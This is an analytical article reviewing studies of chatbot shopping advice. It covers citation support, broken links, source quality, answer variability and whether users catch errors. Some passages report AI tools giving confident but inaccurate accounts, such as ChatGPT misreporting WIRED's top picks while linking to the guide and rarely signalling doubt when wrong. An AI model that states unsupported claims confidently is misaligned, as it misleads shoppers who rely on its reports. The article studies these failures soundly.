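A shopper who doubts a recommendation can open the links shown with it. OpenAI and Microsoft pointed this out when Which? criticised their chatbots, and it is a fair reply if the links support the advice. Suppose a chatbot states that a certain cordless vacuum makes only 60 decibels. It may give no link for this, or a link that leads to an error page. The link may open a page that has no noise figure, or has one for a different vacuum. Or the page may give that figure but belong to the maker, who measured the noise on the lowest setting.

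Shoppers notice a missing or broken link as soon as they look for it. They have to read the page to discover that it doesn't contain the claim, and they have to know something about who wrote a source to recognise that it is poor.

### Citation recall and citation precision

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) proposed two measures of citation quality. Citation recall is the share of an answer's factual sentences that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they belong to.

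A chatbot's answer about a vacuum might have four sentences. The sentence about its weight has two links, and both pages confirm it. The sentence about battery life has one link, which also confirms it. The sentence about noise links to a test of another model, and the sentence about how easily the bin empties has no link. The citations support two of the four sentences, so recall is 50%. Three of the four links support their sentence, so precision is 75%.

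A link that supports only half a sentence can still count towards precision. If a chatbot calls a vacuum "light and quiet" and cites one page for the weight and another for the noise, both links count, because together they support the whole claim.

In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat, and had people check the answers against the sources they cited. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). The researchers left out ChatGPT because it didn't yet show citations in its text. The results are now out of date, and few of the questions were about shopping.

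Liu and colleagues expected a source for every statement about the world, however obvious, so an unsupported sentence could easily be true. Neither measure covers whether the cited page is right. A chatbot that copied a maker's sales page word for word and linked to it would score 100% on both, even if the page's claims were false.

The researchers thought that systems which copied or closely paraphrased their sources had higher precision, but that the copied text was often barely relevant to the question. Precision and perceived usefulness had a correlation of −0.96, though a figure that extreme probably comes from the averages of four systems, which is very little data.

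### Missing and broken links

Chatbots still leave out sources fairly often. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues put real shopping questions to the public websites in September 2026, ChatGPT and Gemini each showed at least one source about 79% of the time. Google showed at least one in 120 of the 134 AI Overviews the researchers could read. When Gemini cited sources, the passages with links made up a median of 39% of the text. Some of the rest would have been questions to the shopper and other text that needs no source, so this doesn't mean 61% of the advice was unsupported.

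Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, collected many more answers, but on a narrower subject. They sent 651 questions about American home internet services to three companies' models every day from late June to late September. ChatGPT's model gave no citation in 30.8% of its answers, Gemini's in 15.6% and Perplexity's in 95.8%. These were small, cheap models used through the developer APIs, and Perplexity's website already cited its sources when Liu and colleagues tested it in 2023, so the 95.8% figure is probably a poor guide to what Perplexity's users see.

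Broken links were a serious problem in early 2025. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published that March, describes a test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. The centre took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 had the highest, at 94%.

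Grok 3 gave citations that led to error pages for 154 of the 200 prompts. More than half of Gemini's responses also cited invented or broken web addresses, but the other tools did this much less. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles but signalled doubt only 15 times. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok identified more articles correctly than the free versions, but they also made more errors because they declined to answer less often.

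The Tow Center tested whether chatbots could identify the source of news excerpts, which few shoppers ask them to do. It also picked only excerpts that Google could find within its first three results, so the test was bound to favour search. Some publishers had blocked the chatbots from their sites, which most shops and review sites presumably have less reason to do. But chatbots should indicate when they can't find an article, and most seldom did.

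Invented links have probably become rare in ChatGPT since then. When Chen and Koudas repeated their questions in a way that let them see what ChatGPT's model retrieved, all 22,315 links it cited were among the pages its search had returned. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found the same for the model they tested through OpenAI's API. A link from a search tool can still lead to a page that the owner has since moved or deleted, and nobody seems to have counted how often this happens with product advice. The nearest figure comes from Searchable, which found that about one in 15 of the web addresses chatbots gave for British retailers was dead or belonged to someone else.

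### Pages that do not contain the claim

In 2026 WIRED tested whether ChatGPT could report the magazine's own product picks. LLMBase's *ChatGPT Product Recommendations Test Shows Consistent Accuracy Problems* (2026) summarises the results. When WIRED asked for the best televisions according to its reviewers, ChatGPT linked to the magazine's buying guide but put an LG QNED evo Mini-LED first. The guide's top pick was the TCL QM6K, and it didn't recommend the LG at all.

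For headphones, ChatGPT said WIRED recommended Apple's AirPods Max 2, which its reviewers hadn't tested yet. For laptops, it named an older MacBook Air than the one on the page it linked to. When asked about the television, ChatGPT said it had substituted a more generic Mini-LED set for the real pick. A model's explanation of its own mistake is another generated answer, so even a plausible one like this is poor evidence of what went wrong.

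LLMBase doesn't give the number of questions or the version of ChatGPT, so these cases can't provide an error rate. WIRED also loses commission when people stop at ChatGPT's answer instead of using the links in its guides. Even so, the mistakes are easy to verify and could mislead shoppers. The television answer looked credible because the link was genuine and WIRED does test televisions, but it named the wrong product. A person who typed "WIRED best TV" into a search engine would very likely have found the guide and read the correct name.

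Chatbots can also agree with reviewers. In TechRadar's *I asked ChatGPT for the best TV to watch the World Cup*, ChatGPT recommended LG's C5, which was also the magazine's best-rated television. The writer asked only one question, and asked for a good television rather than TechRadar's opinion, so the result shows that ChatGPT can choose well but not that it reports sources accurately.

The largest recent measurement of whether cited sources support AI-generated claims covers Google's AI Overviews. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports a test that Oumi, a startup that sells tools for building AI models, ran at the request of *The New York Times*. Oumi typed factual questions from SimpleQA, a public benchmark, into Google and kept 1,609 overviews whose cited passages it could retrieve. It used GPT-5 to check whether each overview answered the question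 correctly, and a model it had built for the purpose to check whether the cited passages supported each claim.

About 91% of the overviews had the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported by their sources. The sources supported 67% of individual claims, and an overview contained about three claims on average, so most overviews had at least one unsupported claim.

This 67% can't be read as progress from the 51.5% recall of 2023, because Liu and colleagues counted sentences, Oumi counted claims, and the systems, questions and graders all differed. Oumi's own comparison over time suggests that citation support got worse. It tested 158 questions both before and after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3 between late 2025 and early 2026. The share of correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, but the share of overviews that were correct and had at least one unsupported claim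 also rose, from 37% to 56%.

These last two figures are shares of all 158 answers, although press reports described them as shares of the correct answers. Among correct answers, the share rose from about 42% to 60%. Either way, the increase is too large to attribute to chance.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. Webb replies to the first objection that Gemini models score within about three percentage points of their original results on a corrected version that Google made. That is a fair reply about accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the sources would support the claims equally often on both versions. The second objection matters more here, because the benchmark consists of difficult factual questions with one right answer, and a question about vacuums is rarely like that.

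Oumi's method may also have been too harsh. It checked each claim only against the passage that Google's link highlights, so support elsewhere on the page didn't count. Oumi's marking model made few mistakes in a sample that a person checked by hand, but the sample had only 25 overviews.

An overview that is right is mostly a nuisance to a shopper if its cited sources don't support it. It becomes dangerous when the shopper opens a link to check the one claim that matters, finds nothing about it, and has to decide whether to believe the chatbot anyway.

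### What kinds of page chatbots cite

A claim can match its cited source and still be poorly supported if the source itself is weak. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most common of the 5,380 sources in Oumi's test. The overviews cited Facebook in 7% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones.

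That is a poor record for factual questions, though owners' posts are more useful on matters such as durability. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues classified the websites that each system showed with its product advice, and the mix differed a lot between systems. Magazines and other sites that publish reviews made up 56.7% of the websites ChatGPT showed and 45.2% of Gemini's, but only 25.4% of those in AI Overviews. The overviews drew more evenly on forums and social media (22.2%), shops (17.8%) and manufacturers (16.1%).

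The most common website in ChatGPT's answers was TechRadar, which appeared in 13.8% of the answers that had sources, followed by Tom's Guide with 12.0%. For Gemini it was PCMag, with 12.4%. Reddit appeared in 35% of AI Overviews and YouTube in 30%.

This result appears to favor ChatGPT and Gemini, since most people would rather have a magazine's review than a shop's description. But a language model classified the sources from their page titles and addresses, and the researchers checked only a sample by eye. The label also covers any site that publishes reviews, and Bevendorff and colleagues found that hardly any of the common review sites test products.

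About 40% of ChatGPT's answers with sources, and a third of Gemini's, showed only one type of source, compared with an eighth of AI Overviews. An answer based on three magazines may be sound, but it won't include problems that owners found, such as a battery that faded.

Another weakness is that a language model may have written the cited page. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) looked for such pages among the sources cited in 2,848 answers from four AI search engines. About 16% of the cited sources were AI-generated, according to *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026). The questions were about politics, health and the environment, so the share for products could be higher or lower. A generated page isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't contain a new test of a vacuum, so a chatbot that cites one is summarising another model's summary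 of existing information.

### How far the sources explain the advice

Even accurate citations to good pages may not show why a chatbot chose a product. Chen and Koudas looked at cases where ChatGPT's model named an internet provider that the question hadn't mentioned. In 46% of them, none of the cited pages named that provider, so the name apparently came from the model's training. The model also often included provider names from its training in its searches, which made pages about those providers more likely to turn up.

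They then tested whether a product's name alone could change the advice. They gave the model real questions with profiles of five products, and told it that the names were random and meant nothing. The model had to choose a top three from the five, so each profile should have been chosen about 60% of the time. The same profile was in the top three in 80% of the answers under one name and in 39% under another.

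In a related test, the researchers showed the model the companies' real names with some sets of profiles and hid them with others. Spectrum, a cable company, lost 33 percentage points when the model could see its name, while Google Fiber gained 12. Many of the questions were about fibre internet, so the model was using something true about Spectrum that wasn't in the profile. A knowledgeable friend would do the same, but a shopper who opens every link won't find that information.

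These experiments used GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, without web search. A larger model might stick more closely to the facts it is given. The finding about unsupported names, however, comes from ordinary answers with search switched on. It also concerns home internet, a market with a few big brands that any model would recall. In a second set of questions, about business software from little-known firms, ChatGPT's model recalled few of the vendors and depended much more on pages that named them. A chatbot may likewise name an obscure vacuum brand only if a cited page names it.

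Chatbots also retrieve far more pages than they cite. Using OpenAI's API, which let them see both retrieved and cited pages, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that a search returned 37 pages on average, of which about three were cited. Chen and Koudas counted 26 pages retrieved and three cited, and found that the model often retrieved comparison articles and Reddit threads but seldom cited them.

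When ChatGPT searches more thoroughly, it retrieves many more pages but cites only slightly more. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded the data that ChatGPT's website sends to the browser, which includes the pages it retrieves. GPT-5.5 in its quick mode ran one or two searches per answer, retrieved about 23 main pages and cited six or seven. GPT-5.4 in its slower "thinking" mode ran about 12 searches, retrieved 74 pages and cited eight. The two models didn't answer the same set of questions. The researchers also counted pages grouped behind a link as cited, so their citation counts are generous.

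A chatbot can reasonably read 37 pages and cite three, as a person who spent an evening researching vacuums probably would. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the other 34 pages influenced the answer. If 20 of them contained complaints about the battery, the shopper would want to know, but couldn't learn that from the three links.

### Asking the same question again

Most research on citations treats an answer as if it were the only one the system could give. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) notes that researchers had studied whether citations support an answer but had neglected whether the same citations would appear if the question were asked again. Shoppers face the same problem with products, because a chatbot may not recommend the same ones each time.

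Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ran the fullest test of this for consumer advice. They took 117 real requests for physical products from their collection, kept the original spelling, and submitted each request three times to each of five services: the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, the corresponding APIs, and Google Search, where they checked whether an AI Overview appeared. Of the 1,755 attempts, 1,536 produced a response. The repeats were typically about two hours apart. The researchers connected from the Netherlands without logging in and opened a fresh browser profile for each chatbot question, so memory and earlier chats couldn't explain any differences.

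They compared answers using Jaccard overlap, the number of products two answers share divided by the number of different products the two name altogether. If one answer names vacuums A, B and C and the other names A, B, D and E, they share two of five products, so the overlap is 0.4. The score ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists.

| | Product overlap between repeats | Website overlap between repeats | States a pick in the first person | Calls a product "best" |
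|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.178 | 0.260 | 79% | 73% |
| Gemini | 0.287 | 0.298 | 7% | 43% |
| AI Overviews | 0.421 | 0.459 | 2% | 48% |

Jaccard overlap can make lists seem less similar than they are. Two lists of five products score only 0.25 if they share two products and 0.43 if they share three. If every answer named five products, ChatGPT would repeat one or two of them when asked again, Gemini a little over two, and AI Overviews about three. ChatGPT's answers differed from each other about as much as they differed from AI Overviews.

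Part of Google's lead may come from the method, because the researchers kept one browser profile for the Google searches. The overlap figures for AI Overviews cover only the minority of searches that produced one.

ChatGPT and Gemini mostly showed different websites for the same question. On average they shared 5.4% of the websites they showed, and in 76.7% of comparisons they shared none. A shopper who asks both therefore gets two nearly separate sets of sources, which is useful for checking. Repeating the question to ChatGPT alone also helped, raising the number of different websites from 2.65 after one answer to 5.56 after three.

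Lists of recommendations also rarely repeated in other tests. Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time* describes a study by Rand Fishkin of SparkToro, a market research firm, and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe, which tracks brands in AI answers. They had 600 volunteers enter 12 prompts into ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI nearly 3,000 times in total. The chance of getting the same list of brands twice was under 1 in 100, and the chance of getting it in the same order was closer to 1 in 1,000.

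Vikati and Ong's *Why AI Product Recommendations Keep Changing* reports an undated test of 132 product questions, in which ChatGPT's repeated answers had an average overlap of 0.278. That is higher than the 0.178 measured in September 2026, but the tests used different questions, versions of ChatGPT and ways of naming products, so the difference doesn't show that ChatGPT has become less consistent. ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode agreed on 47% of the 132 questions.

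One reason answers to the same question vary is that a language model picks each word partly at random, so two answers can diverge from the first sentence. Developers can reduce this randomness, but *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) cites tests in which some variation remained even at the lowest setting, because of rounding in the calculations and the way computers process many requests together.

Web search adds more variation. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT's model wrote new searches each time. Between two runs on the same day, the overlap was only 0.027 for the searches and 0.15 for the pages cited. When Jiang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 each question 20 times on ChatGPT's website, it retrieved 132 different pages per question, and 44.5% of them appeared only once.

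Vikati and Ong found that a chatbot's answers were steadier when it didn't search the web, with an overlap of 0.312 without searching and 0.144 with it. But when Chen and Koudas compared how the model ranked the same companies, searching made almost no difference to consistency for big internet providers and made the rankings much steadier for little-known software firms. Searching probably helps most when the model has little information about the products from its training.

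### Why tests through an API may not show what shoppers see

Researchers often test chatbots through APIs because it is cheap and they can choose the model. Several results, including Mercor's benchmark and most of Chen and Koudas's figures, come from such tests. These results apply to shoppers only if the app behaves the same way.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues compared the chatbots' websites with their APIs by sending each question to the API a fraction of a second after the website had answered. On average, ChatGPT's website and API shared 12.0% of the sites they cited, and Gemini's shared 14.8%. In 60.9% of the ChatGPT comparisons, the two answers had no cited site in common. Some of this difference is ordinary variation between answers, since two answers from ChatGPT's website shared only 26.0% of their sites, and two from Gemini's shared 29.8%. Switching to the API roughly halved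 that overlap.

The APIs and websites also cited different kinds of source. ChatGPT's API cited manufacturers such as Nvidia and Asus more often, while its website favoured technology magazines. Gemini's API was 44 percentage points more likely to show YouTube and 29 points more likely to show Reddit. A researcher who used only the APIs would wrongly conclude that the answers shoppers see rely heavily on manufacturers' own pages in ChatGPT and mostly on social media in Gemini.

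The audit doesn't explain why the apps and APIs differ. The companies may use different models, search tools or instructions in each. ChatGPT doesn't show logged-out visitors which model they are using. When the researchers asked, it named GPT-5.6 Luna, which they then chose for the API, but a chatbot can misidentify its own model.

Jiang and colleagues came to a similar conclusion with more repetition. They asked 80 questions 20 times each on ChatGPT's website and through the API, and collected five pages of Google results for each question. For GPT-5.5, the API and Google results together included only 26.2% of the pages that ChatGPT's website cited. They included 48.7% of the cited sites, so the API is a better guide to which publishers ChatGPT uses than to which articles. Only a quarter of the questions asked for a recommendation, and half were in Chinese.

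Unannounced model changes can complicate tests of the website. In Jiang and colleagues' work, two sessions switched to a different model after 14 and 16 answers. The same could presumably happen to a shopper who asks many questions in one session.

### Does variation make the advice unreliable?

Part of the variation behind the low overlap figures is only in the product names, so those figures alone don't show that advice which changes every two hours is worth little. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products, so the true overlap is higher than they report. Identifying which products an answer recommends is also hard. In *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026), two language models listed the recommended brands in the same answers, and their lists overlapped by only 0.65 to 0.67. A single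 model read all the answers in the September audit, which should make its errors more uniform, but it surely made some.

More importantly, several products may suit the shopper equally well. Suppose 18 vacuums would, and a chatbot names five of them at random. Two such answers would share 1.4 vacuums on average, and the overlap would be about 0.17, almost the same as ChatGPT's, even though every recommendation was good. The audit used short, loose requests, so it's quite possible that 18 products would satisfy one of them.

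Fishkin and O'Donnell's figures are no more alarming. A chatbot that picked three brands at random from ten good ones would repeat the same three once in 120 tries on average, and in the same order once in 720. Real chatbots are more consistent than that in one respect, because some brands appeared in 60% to 90% of the answers to a prompt. When the volunteers wrote hundreds of their own requests for headphones, the wording varied widely, but Bose, Sony, Apple and Sennheiser still appeared most of the time.

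This defence gets weaker as the request gets narrower. For the gaming mouse request in ShoppingComp, only 3 of 34 candidates met every requirement. If a chatbot named three mice and then, on a second try, three different ones, at least three of the six would be wrong. The defence also fails for facts. A vacuum has one weight and one list price at a given shop, so the conflicting answers Product.ai found can't all be right.

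It also fails when a chatbot confidently picks one product. Asked which phone has the best camera, ChatGPT said "my pick right now is" the iPhone 17 Pro Max, while Google's AI Overview said reviewers widely rate the Oppo Find X9 Ultra as the best. Vikati and Ong asked ChatGPT several times for the best no-fee travel credit card, and it recommended one from Bank of America, then one from Chase, then one from Bilt. Either at least two of those answers were wrong, or the cards are about equally good and ChatGPT should not have presented any of them as the best.

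A chatbot that wrote "any of these three would suit you" could have been right every time, even if it named the same products, because it would have conveyed how little separates them. By that standard, ChatGPT's style is the worst of the three systems in the September audit, because it states a personal preference most often and its list is the least stable. The audit doesn't report how often ChatGPT's first choice changed, and that could be steadier than the products below it. Chen and Koudas found that when ChatGPT's answers named two internet providers, the same one came first about four times in five.

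Stable advice can still be wrong, because a chatbot can repeat the same mistake every time. Owners on a forum also recommend different vacuums, as do testers, but a shopper can see that disagreement in one thread or on one page of results. A shopper who asks a chatbot once sees only one answer and has no sign that the next would differ.

Shoppers can get some idea of how much the advice varies by asking the same question three or four times in new conversations. If the pick changes each time, they can treat the products as roughly equal and choose on price, or add requirements until the chatbot gives consistent answers. If the same vacuum keeps coming up, it deserves a closer look, though the chatbot may be picking it only because the brand is famous. In Chen and Koudas's experiments, a familiar name was enough for one product to be ranked above another with identical specifications.

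## Whether shoppers notice when a chatbot is wrong

Shoppers open a link or ask a question again only if they suspect the first answer is wrong. If they suspect nothing, they may fall into overreliance, which means acting on a tool's wrong output when a check would have revealed the error.

### Choosing between two cars

Spatharioti and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested whether shoppers notice a chatbot's mistakes in spring 2023. They recruited 90 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online jobs, and asked them to imagine running a delivery service in a city. Each participant made five choices, each between two SUVs. The right choice was the SUV with more cargo space, measured with the seats folded down, relative to its length, because it had to hold parcels and still be easy to park.

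The researchers randomly gave each participant either a search engine built on Bing or a tool built on GPT-3.5, which answered in sentences but couldn't hold a conversation. They drew the first four pairs of cars at random from eight popular models. Everyone got the same fifth pair, which included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner because the GPT-3.5 tool tended to give that car's cargo space with the seats up.

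| | Search engine | GPT-3.5 tool |
|---|---|---|
| Time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Searches per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Right choice, four routine pairs | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Right choice, fifth pair | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.10 | 4.41 |

People with the GPT-3.5 tool took about half as long and liked it much better. On the routine pairs they were also right slightly more often, but the three-point gap could easily be chance in a group this small. On the fifth pair they did about as well as they would have by guessing.

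That mistake can reverse the choice. Suppose one car holds 90 cubic feet with the seats down and 47 with them up, and a rival of the same length holds 63 with the seats down. The first car is the better choice, but a tool that compares 47 with 63 will recommend the rival. Both figures are correct measurements of real cars, so neither looks invented.

The search records show that nobody caught the mistake. Of the 51 people who used the GPT-3.5 tool, 27 got a wrong answer, and all 27 chose the wrong car. The other 24 got a right answer and chose correctly. Some of them got the right answer because they had put the question in their own words instead of pasting in the instructions. The 47% is therefore the share of people who happened to get a right answer. None of the 27 who saw the wrong figure searched for it again, although it was oddly small for a large SUV and the tool had instructions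 to show its working.

Participants also rated the two tools as equally reliable. They couldn't rate the GPT-3.5 tool lower for an error they hadn't noticed, so high satisfaction with a chatbot is poor evidence that its advice is right.

### How common such errors would have to be

These results allow a rough calculation of when the faster tool stops being the better one. Let *h* be the share of a shopper's decisions that resemble the fifth pair, with the rest resembling the routine pairs. The shopper's accuracy is then:

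- with the GPT-3.5 tool, 95.3 × (1 − *h*) + 47 × *h*
- with the search engine, 92.3 × (1 − *h*) + 93 × *h*

The tool gains 3.0 points on each routine decision and loses 46 on each hard one. If *h* is the share of decisions that are hard, the gains and losses are equal when 3.0 × (1 − *h*) = 46 × *h*, which gives *h* = 3.0 / 49, or about 6%. If more than about one decision in 16 is hard, like the 4Runner one, the person with the search engine makes more right choices.

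The 6% break-even point may be too high, because it depends on the three-point gap on routine pairs. If that gap was chance and the two tools are equally accurate on easy choices, the break-even point is zero, and the search engine is more accurate overall as soon as there are any hard choices. If the true gap is larger than three points, the break-even point is higher.

The calculation also leaves out the value of time. Over 100 decisions, the GPT-3.5 tool would save about three hours. If 10% of the decisions were hard, its user would make about two more wrong choices than the person who searched, or roughly one for every hour and a half saved. Many people would accept that when buying a kettle, but few would when buying a car.

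Today's error rates aren't a direct substitute for *h*. Product.ai found that about 15% of the prices it could check were wrong, but a wrong price matters here only if it changes which product the shopper picks. A vacuum that costs £10 more than the chatbot said may still be the best choice.

GPT-3.5 is also long outdated, and the tool could not search the web. A current chatbot would probably find a page with the right figure for the 4Runner, though chatbots still confuse versions of a product in much the same way. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the paper, adds that the tool showed no sources because the researchers had no suitable system at the time. Some participants complained about the missing sources, which left them no easy way to verify an answer.

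The task probably favoured the search engine in one respect, because websites already compare popular cars side by side. Many participants found such a page and got all four measurements from it. Someone comparing two little-known vacuums may find no such page. Spatharioti and colleagues also expect AI tools to have a bigger advantage when people don't yet know which products to compare, which is how most consumer research starts.

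Participants earned a flat $4 and no bonus for right answers, so some may have just repeated what the tool told them. People spending their own money on a car would presumably take more care. But the search group had no bonus either, so low effort alone can't explain the difference between the groups.

### Marking the doubtful numbers

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tried to help people spot the figures most likely to be wrong. All 120 participants used an AI tool, this time built on the even older GPT-3, which let the researchers see the probability the model assigned to each number it wrote. One group saw plain text. Another saw numbers in red if their probability was 50% or less, and a third also saw the more probable numbers in green.

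The third of the three pairs of cars was the hard one. On that pair, 26% of people who saw plain text chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw red numbers only and 58% of those who saw both colours.

The colours worked by prompting people to search again. Among those who began by asking for the full comparison, 2 of the 19 who saw plain text ran a useful follow-up search on the second pair, where the answer was right, and 2 did on the third, where it was wrong. With colours, 5 of 24 did on the second pair and 15 of 31 on the third. People who saw colours therefore checked more when the answer was wrong, which is better than checking everything. Their ratings of the tool's reliability did not fall significantly.

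If a cue like this raised accuracy on hard choices in the first experiment from 47% to 75%, the break-even point would move from 6% to 14%. That is only an illustration, because the two experiments used different models.

The researchers also designed the second experiment so that checking would help. They gave the model correct measurements for everything except the first search on the third pair, so anyone who asked again was likely to get the right answer. A real chatbot might repeat its mistake. They also made sure that the model had low confidence in the wrong figure. A chatbot that copies a seats-up figure from a web page could have high confidence in it, and the colours would then make the figure look reliable. Even in this favourable setting, more than 40% of the people who saw colours chose the wrong car.

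Bo, Wan and Anderson had less success with similar cues in *To Rely or Not to Rely* (2024), when they gave 400 people an AI's advice on logic problems and on estimating numbers from pictures. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of such experiments, highlighting and a permanent disclaimer in this experiment each reduced overreliance in at least some cases, but generally didn't help people tell good advice from bad. A shopper who becomes equally wary of every figure will reject some correct ones and gain little.

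### Links and warnings

Most chatbots offer links instead of coloured numbers. A link could make people more careful by giving them something to check, or less careful by making the answer look well researched.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) tested how the presentation of search information affects trust, using 4,927 people chosen to represent American adults. Participants read answers taken from Google's AI Overviews and rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy they were. Some saw the same information presented as ordinary search results, and others saw AI answers with added features such as links or highlighting.

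Links raised people's trust in the AI answers, and broken or invented links raised it just as much as valid ones. Trust fell when highlighting showed the AI's level of confidence, even when some of it marked high-confidence passages. A company that wants people to trust its chatbot therefore has a reason to add links and leave out signs of doubt, although Spatharioti and colleagues found that such signs led to better choices.

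On average, people trusted AI answers slightly less than ordinary results, but this difference did not hold in one of Li and Aral's statistical checks, while their other main results did. The questions covered topics such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Links significantly raised trust on only three of the nine topics, so their effect may well differ for products such as vacuum cleaners. Li and Aral also warn that product searches could give different results.

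A different experiment found more benefit from links. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues gave people right and wrong AI answers to difficult factual questions. When the answers had no sources or explanation, people agreed with 78.2% of the wrong ones and 67.2% of the right ones. The researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong, so these figures don't mean that people generally prefer false answers. Adding an explanation made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while adding sources made them rely less on wrong ones.

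The two findings are compatible, because a link can make an answer look more trustworthy to everyone and still help those who open it. Whether links help shoppers overall would depend on how many click and on whether the page contradicts the chatbot. When ChatGPT misreported the top television in WIRED's buying guide, the guide plainly contradicted it, but only people who opened the guide could see that.

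Specific warnings seem to work better than general ones. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial in which medical students who saw the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" followed its diagnostic advice about as much as students who didn't see it. In another experiment in their review, people caught more errors after reading a description of where the AI tended to fail. By analogy, "check that the battery life is for this exact model" should help a vacuum buyer more than Google's statement that AI Overviews can make mistakes, though the review includes no test of such a warning on shoppers.

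Asking another AI to check a chatbot's answer can backfire. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for judging AI-generated answers: the source document, the most relevant passages from it, and an AI explanation that also recommended whether to accept the answer. People with the AI explanation accepted more answers and missed more errors, though they didn't say they trusted it more than the other aids. When the answers were lists or summaries, as most shopping advice is, people tended to do best with the whole document, though the differences were small.

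### How often people check

Few experiments track what people click. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people made decisions with an AI's help and could click links or search the web. Some saw answers with uncertainty marked for each relation, which is roughly an individual claim. Those participants clicked a link in 11.8% of cases where the AI was right and 20.4% of cases where it was wrong.

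The marks therefore led people to check the sources at better moments, but people still opened no link in about four out of five cases where the AI was wrong. Some searched the web instead. People who saw no marks, or saw them on individual words, checked no more when the AI was wrong than when it was right. This matches the result for the plain-text group in the Microsoft experiment, but not the success of the coloured numbers. The results may differ because Spatharioti and colleagues coloured only the numbers, which were exactly what their participants needed to check.

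Surveys give higher figures, and they disagree:

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Omnisend | American shoppers | 56.4% always or usually double-check AI recommendations before buying |
| Gartner | Americans who used AI for a recent purchase | 54% said they had to double-check all the information |
| Rithum | People aged 18 to 27 | 64% buy on an AI recommendation without checking it elsewhere |
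| EY | AI users in general | Fewer than one in three verify what AI produces |

The first figure comes from Practical Ecommerce's *Shoppers Want AI Help, Not Control*, and the last from *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), which cites EY's survey. Omnisend and Rithum both sell services to online retailers. Rithum helps them manage product data, so it benefits if brands believe shoppers act on whatever a chatbot tells them.

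The Omnisend and Rithum answers may conflict less than they seem to. Someone who usually double-checks a chatbot's advice may also have bought a phone case without checking, and could truthfully answer yes to both surveys. Rithum's figure covers only young adults. "Double-check" could also mean anything from reading a laboratory test to glancing at a shop's star rating, which would not have revealed the seats-up error.

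Gartner (2026) surveyed 846 American consumers in late 2025, and 62% of those who had used AI for a recent purchase said that information from it had wasted their time. In the Microsoft experiment, by contrast, people with the AI tool finished in half the time and rated it highly. But they hardly checked anything, and shoppers who check everything lose much of the time they saved by using AI.

### Trust, disappointment and regret

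British shoppers trust AI search moderately. Which?'s *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice* includes a September 2025 survey of 4,189 adults, in which 51% said they used AI to search the web. Of these, 47% trusted the information to a "great" or "reasonable" extent, as did 65% of frequent users. Li and Aral found the same pattern in the United States.

Frequent users may have learned from experience that the answers are usually right, or people who trusted AI from the start may have become its heaviest users. A third explanation, which follows from the Microsoft experiment, is that errors users never notice can't reduce their trust, so people learn less about a chatbot's reliability from daily use than they might think. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

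Thirty-four percent of respondents believed AI takes its information from authoritative sources, but Which? found that it sometimes relied on weaker ones, such as a three-year-old Reddit thread about when to book flights. People who believe the sources are authoritative have less reason to open them.

When people do learn of a mistake, they react strongly. *How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a study led by Sayyed Khawar Abbas of Corvinus University of Budapest. The researchers asked 590 consumers in 15 European countries to read a short story about an AI shopping assistant that gave either a correct or a false recommendation. The false recommendation scored 4.48 for violating expectations, compared with 2.18 for the correct one. People who lost trust in the assistant were less willing to use it again or buy the product. A notice about how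 the system worked didn't soften the reaction.

The study used stories rather than real purchases, and its participants had volunteered online. Still, people evidently rate an assistant lower when they recognise its mistakes. This helps to explain why the equal reliability ratings in the Microsoft experiment are a bad sign, since they suggest that participants missed the errors.

Measuring bad advice by regret has the same weakness, because people regret a purchase only after something goes wrong. A vacuum buyer who never learns that a quieter model cost the same will report no regret. The September 2026 survey of regretted purchases that Walk-Morris reported therefore leaves out the errors people are least likely to notice. Most consumers surveyed thought AI companies were at least partly responsible for the integrity of the sources behind their recommendations.

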